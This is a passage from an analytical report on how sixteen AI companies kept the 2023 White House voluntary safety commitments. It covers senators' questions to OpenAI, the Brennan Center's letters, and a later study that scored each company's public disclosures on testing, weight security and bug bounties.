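SB 53 has since added some enforcement in California. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Each company still writes its own commitments, however. The AI Act goes further for the most capable models by requiring tests and security measures regardless of what the company has promised. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine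 developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Harris also warned that legislation can end up as weak as a pledge. According to the testimony, lobbyists arrive late in the process and change each "shall" to "may".

### The case for voluntary promises

Several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step. Officials could get them much faster than a law and change them more easily, and policymakers could see how a possible rule worked before making it binding. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president for public policy, had told the Washington AI Network that the commitments "served as a foundation for a lot of the work here" and for work with governments abroad.

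The argument that voluntary commitments were faster than legislation is strong. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to test for biological and cyber risks. Congress had no bill close to passing then, and it had still passed none a year later. Critics who preferred a law were comparing the commitments with something the White House could not deliver. Decent evidence also suggests that the commitments served as a base for later rules. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on red-teaming and the security of their model weights, and SB 53 covers some of the same subjects.

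The argument about watching a rule in operation is weaker, because nobody in government was publicly watching. A trial is useful if somebody records what happened and adjusts the rule. The government could easily have started with the bounties. By the end of October 2023, Google's and OpenAI's rules showed that a bounty might meet commitment 4 and still exclude jailbreaks. The terms were the same when Apple signed nine months later.

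Flexibility also mostly favoured the companies. Anthropic and Google could design safety programmes that suited their own products, which a detailed law might have prevented, but OpenAI could also keep its exclusion and Meta could choose its own substitute for a self-replication test.

More than three years after the first commitments, the federal government was still relying on voluntary arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August 2026 to discuss the vetting of advanced models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The 2023 commitments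 were vague but public, so Stein-Perlman could find the gap in commitment 4 by comparing it with the companies' bounty rules. Nobody outside the select group can make a similar comparison with the new framework.

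## Which questions did the companies leave unanswered?

Outsiders could check what the companies had published, but had to ask them about everything else. Between July 2024 and January 2025, a magazine, a group of senators, a trade news site and a policy institute all asked signatories questions. Some companies declined to comment. Others answered a different question from the one they were asked, or gave answers that nobody outside the company could check.

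### Inflection after its founders left

Inflection was the only original signatory that declined to comment for Heikkilä's feature in MIT Technology Review. By July 2024 the company had changed greatly since making the commitments. Reid Hoffman, Karén Simonyan and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2022, according to FedScoop, and Suleyman represented it at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, which also hired much of Inflection's staff.

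Inflection had made the commitments as a company, so all eight stayed with it under its new managers, while Suleyman's work at Microsoft came under Microsoft's own commitments. But many of the people who had run red-teaming exercises, answered bug reports and written up models at Inflection had probably left. The White House had no contractual right to hold the new managers to the commitments, and the text has no clause on what happens when a company changes hands or loses its staff.

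Some promises can also stop requiring any action. A company that stops building advanced models has nothing new to red-team or report on. But it still has to guard the unreleased weights it already holds, because a thief could copy them at any time.

Later evidence suggests that Inflection had not dropped the commitments, despite its silence. In November 2024 a spokesperson told FedScoop that its commitments remained, and in January 2025 the company responded to the Brennan Center on all eight, as the center's published emails show. Few of the claims in that response were easy to check. Two exceptions were that Inflection had released a set of safety tests for other researchers to use, and that it ran its bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Inflection also said that it "frequently" worked with advocacy groups and regularly took part in workshops with governments,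 but it did not name any of the groups or workshops.

### Twelve questions for OpenAI

Five US senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July 2024 and asked for answers by 13 August (US Senate, 2024). They were responding to press reports about OpenAI, some based on information from former employees, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024). The reports covered a hack, restrictive staff agreements and the hurried testing of GPT-4o. Only the last of the letter's twelve questions is directly about the White House commitments, though several others cover the same subjects.

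Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. Altman posted a short statement on X the next day. In the table, "none reported" means press accounts of the letter and the post mention no answer. Kwon may have discussed some of these subjects in passages that reporters left out.

| What the senators asked | Reported answer, 31 July to 1 August | What followed |
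|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its pledge of 20% of its computing for safety research? | Yes, over several years and across the company | No figure for how much it had used |
| 2. Will it stop enforcing permanent agreements not to criticise the company? | Yes, unless the agreement binds both sides | Another senator asked for the revised agreements |
| 3. Will it drop other terms that could penalise staff who speak out, such as limits on selling shares? | It had never cancelled shares that staff had earned, and would not | – |
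| 4. Can staff raise safety and security concerns, and have they raised any about security? | They have ways to do so; no answer on whether they had | – |
| 5. How does it stop thieves or foreign adversaries from taking its models? | None reported | In January 2025 it cited restricted access and test break-ins |
| 6. Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for its suppliers? | None reported | – |
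| 7. Do independent experts test its systems before release? | None reported | In January 2025 it named METR and Apollo Research |
| 8. Will independent experts have a role in testing and governance, such as on its safety committee? | It cited the committee, which was reviewing its practices | In September 2024 it adopted the committee's advice, including "independent governance" |
| 9. Will US agencies get its next foundation model before release? | Altman said an agreement was in progress | The government announced the agreement on 29 August |
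| 10. How does it monitor released models, and what misuse has it found? | None reported | It published reports on influence campaigns it had disrupted |
| 11. Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | None reported | – |
| 12. What documents show how it plans to meet the White House commitments? | None reported | In January 2025 it sent the Brennan Center a numbered list of its work |

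OpenAI had already answered question 7 publicly in May by giving the number of outside testers for GPT-4o. The later reference to METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, was more useful because readers could ask either organization what it had done.

### Twenty per cent of what?

The senators' first question was about a promise OpenAI had made on its own in July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments. When it announced its Superalignment team, OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, the main resource for training and studying large models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, cited sources who said OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power.

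Kwon told the senators that OpenAI was still upholding the pledge. NDTV (2024) reported this as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which is also how the senators had phrased their question. The original promise was much smaller because it covered only 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and secured another 900 over the next four years. 20% of the total would be 200 units, but the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2% of the total.

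Kwon's letter referred to the computing resources "we had secured", so a careful reader could work this out. Altman's post omitted those words and referred to "20% of the computing resources".

The purpose of the computing had also broadened. In 2023 OpenAI had promised it for one problem, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Kwon wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He was partly right, since OpenAI had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute, but they were supposed to contribute to work on that one problem. "Safety efforts" could also include making today's ChatGPT refuse offensive requests, which is useful but not what OpenAI had announced.

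The senators had asked what steps OpenAI was taking to set aside computing for safety work. Kwon's yes included no figure and no definition of safety work, so they could not check it.

### Keeping shares and selling them

OpenAI's reply to question 3 is the clearest case of a company answering a different question. The senators asked whether OpenAI would give up any remaining means of punishing employees who publicly criticised it, such as stopping them from selling their shares in a "tender offer".

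OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees who wanted to sell mostly had to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from staff. If the company excluded a critic from these sales, that person would still own the shares but might be unable to sell them for years.

Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity (shares or similar stakes that an employee has already earned) and would not do so. Altman made the same point in his post. LatestLY (2024) summarised him as saying that in May the company had voided the terms that would have allowed it to cancel equity. The senators, however, had asked whether employees could sell their shares, not whether they could keep them. If OpenAI never meant to exclude critics from a sale, it could have said so in one sentence.

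OpenAI's answer about non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise the company, was more direct. NDTV reported that OpenAI would not enforce them against current or former employees except where both sides had made the promise. In a letter of 1 August, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, worried that the company's agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected reports to regulators. He still asked for the revised versions, which would show much more clearly than a company summary what employees may say.

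### Early access, misuse and the White House promises

Question 9 got the best answer, though not from Kwon's letter. Altman said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported on 29 August that both companies had signed such agreements, which covered major new models and joint work on reducing risks. The government confirmed OpenAI's agreement, so readers did not have to rely on the company alone. OpenAI later told the Brennan Center that it had given the American and British institutes early access to a research version of o1, which it previewed that September.

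In their hardest question, part of number 10, the senators asked how large a problem would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was highly likely to catch it. Companies usually report how much misuse they caught, which doesn't show how much they missed. For example, OpenAI told the Brennan Center that ChatGPT had rejected an estimated 250,000 or more requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. OpenAI did not say how many requests got through, which a reader would also need to know to judge the safeguard.

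OpenAI's January 2025 list shows that the company could have given the senators a fairly full answer about the White House commitments. Much of the listed work predated the senators' letter, including the December 2023 risk framework, the bug bounty and the decision to join C2PA's steering committee. The list would have been only part of an answer, since the senators wanted to know how OpenAI planned to meet the commitments and the list records what it had done. It was still more than OpenAI appears to have made public in reply to them.

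### A simple question after the election

After Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. A company could have answered with one word and revealed no secrets. Only three clearly affirmed them:

- **Yes:** Inflection, Nvidia and Scale AI.
- **A reply without a plain yes:** Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce.
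- **Declined to comment:** Anthropic and Microsoft.
- **No answer reported:** Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir and Stability AI.

Scale AI said it intended to "follow through on our White House voluntary commitments" and Nvidia said only that its position had not changed, but neither offered any evidence.

The companies that replied indirectly seem to have been addressing the incoming government. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was committed to working with the Trump administration and pointed to two posts in which Altman congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. IBM opposed "mandatory third-party audits" in its statement, though the commitments do not require them. Salesforce, which had reported on all eight commitments two months earlier, began its reply with "Agents are the future of AI" and promised guardrails in general terms. Amazon said it was committed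 to "continued collaboration with policymakers".

The companies had reasons to be vague. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, so a firm promise to keep the commitments might have looked like loyalty to the outgoing president, while a refusal would have drawn bad press. Prem Trivedi of New America told FedScoop that he expected the new administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and the risks of their models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. Both could be right, in which case companies would continue much of the work but disclose less about it.

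Companies were more willing to say in other settings that they were keeping their promises. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reported on 27 November that American AI companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments. Meanwhile, former employees and board members of the major companies were warning lawmakers.

### The Brennan Center's letters

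The Brennan Center's December 2024 requests were a better test because the center asked for specific actions and published the responses. Seven signatories of the White House commitments answered. For each response, the table gives the date, a claim that outsiders could check, and a weaker part.

| Company | Reply in January 2025 | A claim outsiders could check | A weaker part of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
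| Inflection | 16th | A bug bounty run through HackerOne | Work with unnamed advocacy groups |
| OpenAI | 16th | Published reports on GPT-4o, o1 and Sora | Research on fairness, with "limitations" it did not describe |
| Google | 17th | Model cards for its Gemini models | "Ongoing" red-teaming, with no results |
| Palantir | 17th | A public bug bounty | Tools for tracing customers' data, offered as its answer on AI-generated content |
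| Stability AI | 21st | C2PA records on images and video from its online service | Red-teaming by unnamed outside firms |
| Microsoft | 22nd | LinkedIn's display of C2PA records | Nothing about the White House commitments |
| Amazon | 28th | C2PA records on images from its Nova Canvas model | "Best-in-class security" |

Amazon's reply, sent by Ellen Schrantz (2025), was more detailed on some topics than others. Amazon named two models and said that both put invisible watermarks in their output, but it said nothing about protecting its model weights.

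The companies' answers on information sharing were among the least direct. Under that heading, Google listed its contributions to a government research programme and to a shared safety benchmark, a standard set of tests. These may help other researchers, but they are not warnings about a dangerous ability in a Google model. OpenAI reported something closer to what was promised, but under commitment 4. It had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum to build a confidential channel for AI companies to tell each other about dangerous capabilities, including self-replication and help with biological weapons. OpenAI described what the channel "will aim" to do and did not report that any company had used it.

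Microsoft's answer included many numbers, but all of them were about the election accord, which many of the same companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. For example, Microsoft reported training more than 3,000 people in over 20 countries to recognise deepfakes. The center may be partly responsible for what Microsoft left out, since it sent its request to a director who worked on election information. Someone who worked on model testing might have answered the remaining questions.

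The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates companies only on the election accord, not on the White House commitments. The paper takes the companies' claims as given and judges how complete and specific they were. Even by this generous method, companies addressed an average of only about two-thirds of the accord's eight promises each time they reported. The paper also says that outside observers often could not verify the progress companies described.

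### What silence can prove

The center's emails also show mundane reasons a company might not reply. The center sent several requests to general press addresses a week before Christmas and gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", although the 16th was a Thursday. At least four companies had to ask which day it meant. Amazon blamed its delay on staff absences. A Stability AI employee asked for a phone call to provide "off record context" before sending the company's statement, so the published answers may not include everything the center heard.

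Whether companies answered also depended on who asked. The Brennan Center found that 85% of the companies in the election accord gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, while fewer than half replied to the center. Some of the companies that did not reply to the center were evidently able to answer.

A company's silence is evidence that it broke a commitment only to the extent that a company keeping the commitment would have spoken up, which is usually hard to assume. Anthropic declined to comment to FedScoop in November 2024, but at about the same time it listed the White House commitments on its own tracking page. Readers would have been wrong to infer from its refusal that it had abandoned them.

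OpenAI had less excuse for not giving a figure on computing. It could have said what share of the promised amount it had used without revealing how much computing it owned, and a high figure would have answered Kahn's sources. Its failure to give a figure is therefore some evidence that the share was low. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never promised to use the computing evenly.

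## Did the reviews agree, and how have their verdicts held up?

The 2024 reviews rarely contradicted each other outright, mainly because they addressed different questions. MIT Technology Review judged the industry by what six companies told it. Transformer compared the promises with what companies had published and asked Meta about one of the gaps. Amazon and Salesforce chose which of their own work to report. The White House fact sheet didn't assess any company on any commitment, so the table omits it.

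| Commitment | Amazon's and Salesforce's posts | MIT Technology Review | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Red-teaming exercises, with one measured improvement | Good | No sign of self-replication tests at Meta or Microsoft; a rushed week for GPT-4o |
| 3. Model weights | Nothing about weights | Good | Not covered |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Salesforce's bounty spending; nothing from Amazon | More work needed | Arguably kept, but several bounties exclude jailbreaks |
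| 6. Public reporting | Model cards or service cards | More work needed | Red-teaming results not public |

The two journalists' findings on testing are compatible. Heikkilä credited companies for having people inside and outside the company try to break their models. Bye looked at whether the tests covered a danger on the White House's list, and a company can test extensively without covering every danger.

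Both reviews found the companies' handling of outside reports of flaws unsatisfactory, but the magazine called for audits, which the companies had never promised, and Transformer called for bounties that paid for jailbreaks. On public reporting, Fergusson asked for red-teaming results, which the commitment covered, but much of what Hickok asked for went beyond it.

Only the magazine gave a verdict on model weights, and nobody else checked it that summer.

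### A later check on all 16 companies

Wang and colleagues provide the best test of these verdicts. They scored each company on their 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53.3%, though the published abstract gives it as 54%.

The test has two weaknesses. Bommasani worked on the study and had also commented for MIT Technology Review, so the two are not fully independent. The companies also had five more months to act after the first reviews came out. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each earned a point for sharing information with the government because of agreements they signed in August 2024. A high score in December therefore doesn't prove that a favorable verdict in July was right, but a low score is stronger evidence that it was wrong.

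Heikkilä unintentionally graded the strongest companies in the group. The six that answered the magazine were also the six highest scorers, averaging 74%, while the other ten averaged about 41%.

The next table compares the magazine's grades with the study's scores. The figures for the six companies are totals of their points in the detailed tables in the full version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

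| Commitment | Magazine's grade | Score, six companies that replied | Score, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Good | 67% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | More work needed | 83% | 50% |
| 3. Model weights | Good | 44% | 17% |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | More work needed | 75% | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | Good | 100% | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | More work needed | 81% | 64% |
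| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | 75% | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | 50% | 35% |

Wang and colleagues thought their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's, but the agreement is weak for these six companies. The three commitments with the magazine's lowest grade scored between 75% and 83%, and the two with its highest grade scored 75% and 50%.

Scores on different commitments aren't strictly comparable, because some questions were much easier than others. A company could earn three of the four points on information sharing just by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Heikkilä knew about that membership but gave it little weight because it was unclear what the forum would change, so her scepticism is compatible with a score of 83%.

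The two "very good" grades look too generous. Of the six, only Google showed that it had given its trust and safety team real authority or resources. Anthropic earned no points for the commitment on society's greatest challenges. All 16 companies had promised to support efforts to help citizens understand AI, but none had a programme that met the study's standard.

Even some of the points companies earned are weak evidence that they kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, so their scores mostly measure activity that companies disclosed.

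### How "good" became 17%

The magazine and the study differ most on model weights. MIT Technology Review called the companies' work good, while the study's abstract reports an average score of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

The published paper is inconsistent about this average, which is 22.9% in the main text. The difference probably comes from Palantir's score. In the detailed tables, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points automatically because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, but the list of companies at zero still includes it. The 16 companies have 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three points and 8 (16.7%) without them.

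The study asked three questions about each company:

- Did it describe security practices specifically for model weights?
- Did it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Did it limit access to the weights to staff who needed it?

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, Amazon and Google one each, and Meta none. These six, the companies that had answered the magazine, earned 8 of 18 possible points, or 44%. The other ten companies earned no points apart from those Palantir received automatically.

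Widening the group from six companies to 16 lowers the score from 44% to 17%, a drop of about 28 percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from differences in evidence and standards. Its size depends on what score "good" represents, and Heikkilä never had to assign it a number. If "good" means 100%, the remaining gap is 56 points, about two-thirds of the total. If it means 75%, the remaining gap is 31 points, just over half.

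The magazine could ask companies about security work they had not published, but the replies it reported don't explain this second part very well. Microsoft and Anthropic gave the most relevant answers, and the study had already given each of them two points out of three from public documents. Amazon's answer was about data poisoning and prompt injection, and Google's was about using AI for cyber defence in general. Neither answer would have earned a point under the study's criteria, even if it had been published in full.

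Half of the ten points that the six companies missed were for insider-threat programmes. Only Anthropic, of the 16 companies, indicated publicly that it had one. Meta had written only that it intended to set one up. The magazine seems to have accepted less, which probably explains more of the gap than anything companies told it in confidence.

Unpublished work did matter for at least one company outside the six. Inflection told the Brennan Center in January 2025 that it encrypted its weights and ran extra background checks on staff who could handle them. The study had stopped collecting evidence two weeks earlier and gave Inflection zero. Inflection might well have earned a point or two if it had put the same sentences on its website in December.

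Some of the other zeros are also less worrying than they seem, because Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI let people download the weights of their main models. The promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so these companies have less to protect after release, although a thief could still steal a model before then. Without Meta, the score for the companies that answered the magazine rises to 53%.

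The magazine's "good" has not held up, because there was too little public evidence to support any such grade. The study doesn't show that security was bad either, since neither review tested whether an intruder could get at the weights. Wang and colleagues accepted that too much disclosure could itself weaken security, but they pointed out that at least one company had met each of the three criteria in public. The others could presumably have disclosed as much without helping anyone steal the weights.

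### Bounties that count once or twice

The choice of companies matters even more for outside reports of flaws, where the six scored 75% and all 16 scored 34%. Eight companies scored zero. Salesforce was one of them, despite having spent millions on its bounty, because it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The study's average for this commitment is probably too low. The study awarded one point for setting up a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI to an existing bounty, but these are alternatives in the White House text. Google lost a point for extending an old programme instead of starting a new one, and Inflection lost one because it had no old programme to extend. If either option is enough, Adobe, Inflection and all six companies that replied to the magazine kept the promise, and the average for the 16 companies rises to 50%.

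This strengthens the case that the magazine was too harsh on the wording of the commitment. It does not address Transformer's complaint about jailbreaks, because neither of the study's questions covered whether a bounty paid for them.

OpenAI's bug bounty is the only item on which two reviews directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks and wrote that it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". Transformer reported that the bounty excluded such issues. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2023 announcement of the programme, but its rules at launch support Transformer's account. Without the point it received for the bounty, OpenAI would score 80% overall and tie with Anthropic for first place.

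### Testing and published results

The six companies scored 67% on testing, and their private replies to the magazine explain part of what they missed. All six said that outsiders had red-teamed their models, but the study found enough public evidence of this for only four. Microsoft and Amazon did not get the point, though both may have told the magazine the truth. Microsoft had written about building up its capacity for external testing, but had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models.

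Companies lost the other four points because they did not show that they had covered every danger on the White House's list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta tested for self-replication, and a testing framework that Microsoft had published did not include it. They reached the same conclusion as Transformer using different sources, so this criticism has held up well.

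Salesforce received no points for its 19 internal exercises and two external ones. It had not shown that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones were organised and detailed enough to count. The score seems harsh for a business software company, which is unlikely to need many tests for biological weapons, but Salesforce's post did not make clear what its testers were looking for.

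OpenAI's 100% score for testing does not settle the argument over GPT-4o. A company could rush its tests and still get that score if it published a thorough account of them. OpenAI's score rests mainly on its report about o1, a later model, and on a network of outside testers it set up in 2023. The study excluded news reports, so it could not have counted what employees told the Washington Post about the rushed week.

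The score of 81% for public reporting is well above what "more work needed" suggests. Unlike the study, the magazine had asked for more than the companies had promised. Fergusson's narrower complaint, that outsiders didn't know the results of red-teaming, was right about some companies but too sweeping for the industry as a whole. By the end of 2024, Google and Meta had described how they tested their flagship models but had not reported the results, while Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had all published results.

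### Was Apple's score fair?

Apple earned four of the 30 points, for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, reporting what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. It had five months between making the commitments and the end of the study, while the other companies had at least 15. Wang and colleagues noted the difference in a footnote but did not adjust for it.

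The short time matters most for marking AI-generated content. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata (descriptive information stored in the file), but the study found no evidence that it had begun. Tech Brew reported that Apple was still preparing to release its main AI features when it signed. Apple released its image generator to the public only in December 2024.

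A quirk in the scoring also hurt Apple. Companies whose main models don't produce sound or images, such as Cohere, Inflection and Palantir, automatically got four points on that commitment. Apple's models did produce images, so it had to earn the points and got none. If that commitment is left out for everyone, Apple still comes last, but by a smaller margin, scoring 15% while the four companies just above it score 27%.

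Another problem is that several of the promises may not have applied to any of Apple's models by December if it signed the September 2023 version of the text. That version covered only models more powerful than the best one a company already had. Apple had described its main models in a technical report around the time it signed, and it may not have released anything stronger by December.

But the companies had promised to act immediately, and some of the missing work would not have taken long. Apple said in its technical report that it had red-teamed its models manually and automatically, with people from inside and outside the company, but it did not say which risks they had looked for. A few more sentences about those risks might have earned it a point. Apple had also widened its bug bounty to cover Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, but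 not the AI models themselves.

The 13% fairly reflects how little Apple had published, but it is a poor basis for comparing Apple's good faith with that of companies that had three times as long to show results.

### No second or third anniversary review

Nobody appears to have repeated the reviews in July 2025 or July 2026. The closest thing to a second-year review is the study by Wang and colleagues, who first posted it on 11 August 2025, three weeks after the second anniversary, and published it on 15 October. But its evidence comes from the first 17 months, so it cannot show whether the companies kept their promises for any model released in 2025.

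The Brennan Center made a partial check in between, but it rated companies only on the separate elections accord. Anthropic updated its tracking page in July 2026, two days after the third anniversary, but that page is self-reported and covers only one company.

Wang and colleagues released their scores, sources and search scripts, so others could repeat the study without starting from scratch. Anyone who did would need to change some of the questions to capture later improvements. OpenAI already had full marks for its bounty in 2024, so opening a bounty for safety problems in 2026 would not raise its score on the same questions. A company that extended its testing from a week to three months would also get no extra credit.

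### The commitments after Biden

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments. The companies had made them separately from the order, and all but Apple had done so before it was issued. The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

No federal law has done that. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now cover some of the same ground, including safety testing and security for the most advanced models. A company could argue that these laws have replaced part of its promise, and the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or how closely they must match. The argument would be weak for commitment 4, because neither law requires a bug bounty.

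The commitments have lost most of their political backing. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted in November 2024 "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest" under Trump, FedScoop reported. Turner Lee also expected Trump not to honour the commitments in full.

On 23 July 2025, two days after the second anniversary of the commitments, the White House published an AI Action Plan under Trump's executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The plan sets out more than 90 actions for the federal government, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Skadden. Like Biden's fact sheet, which reported on federal agencies, the plan is about what agencies do and does not review what companies had promised.

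By September 2026 the Trump administration had its own voluntary accord with several of the same companies, this time with outside auditors. The 2023 commitments still apply to the 16 companies, though only as voluntary promises. The Biden administration, which asked for them, has left office, and its fact sheets are now on an archived website.
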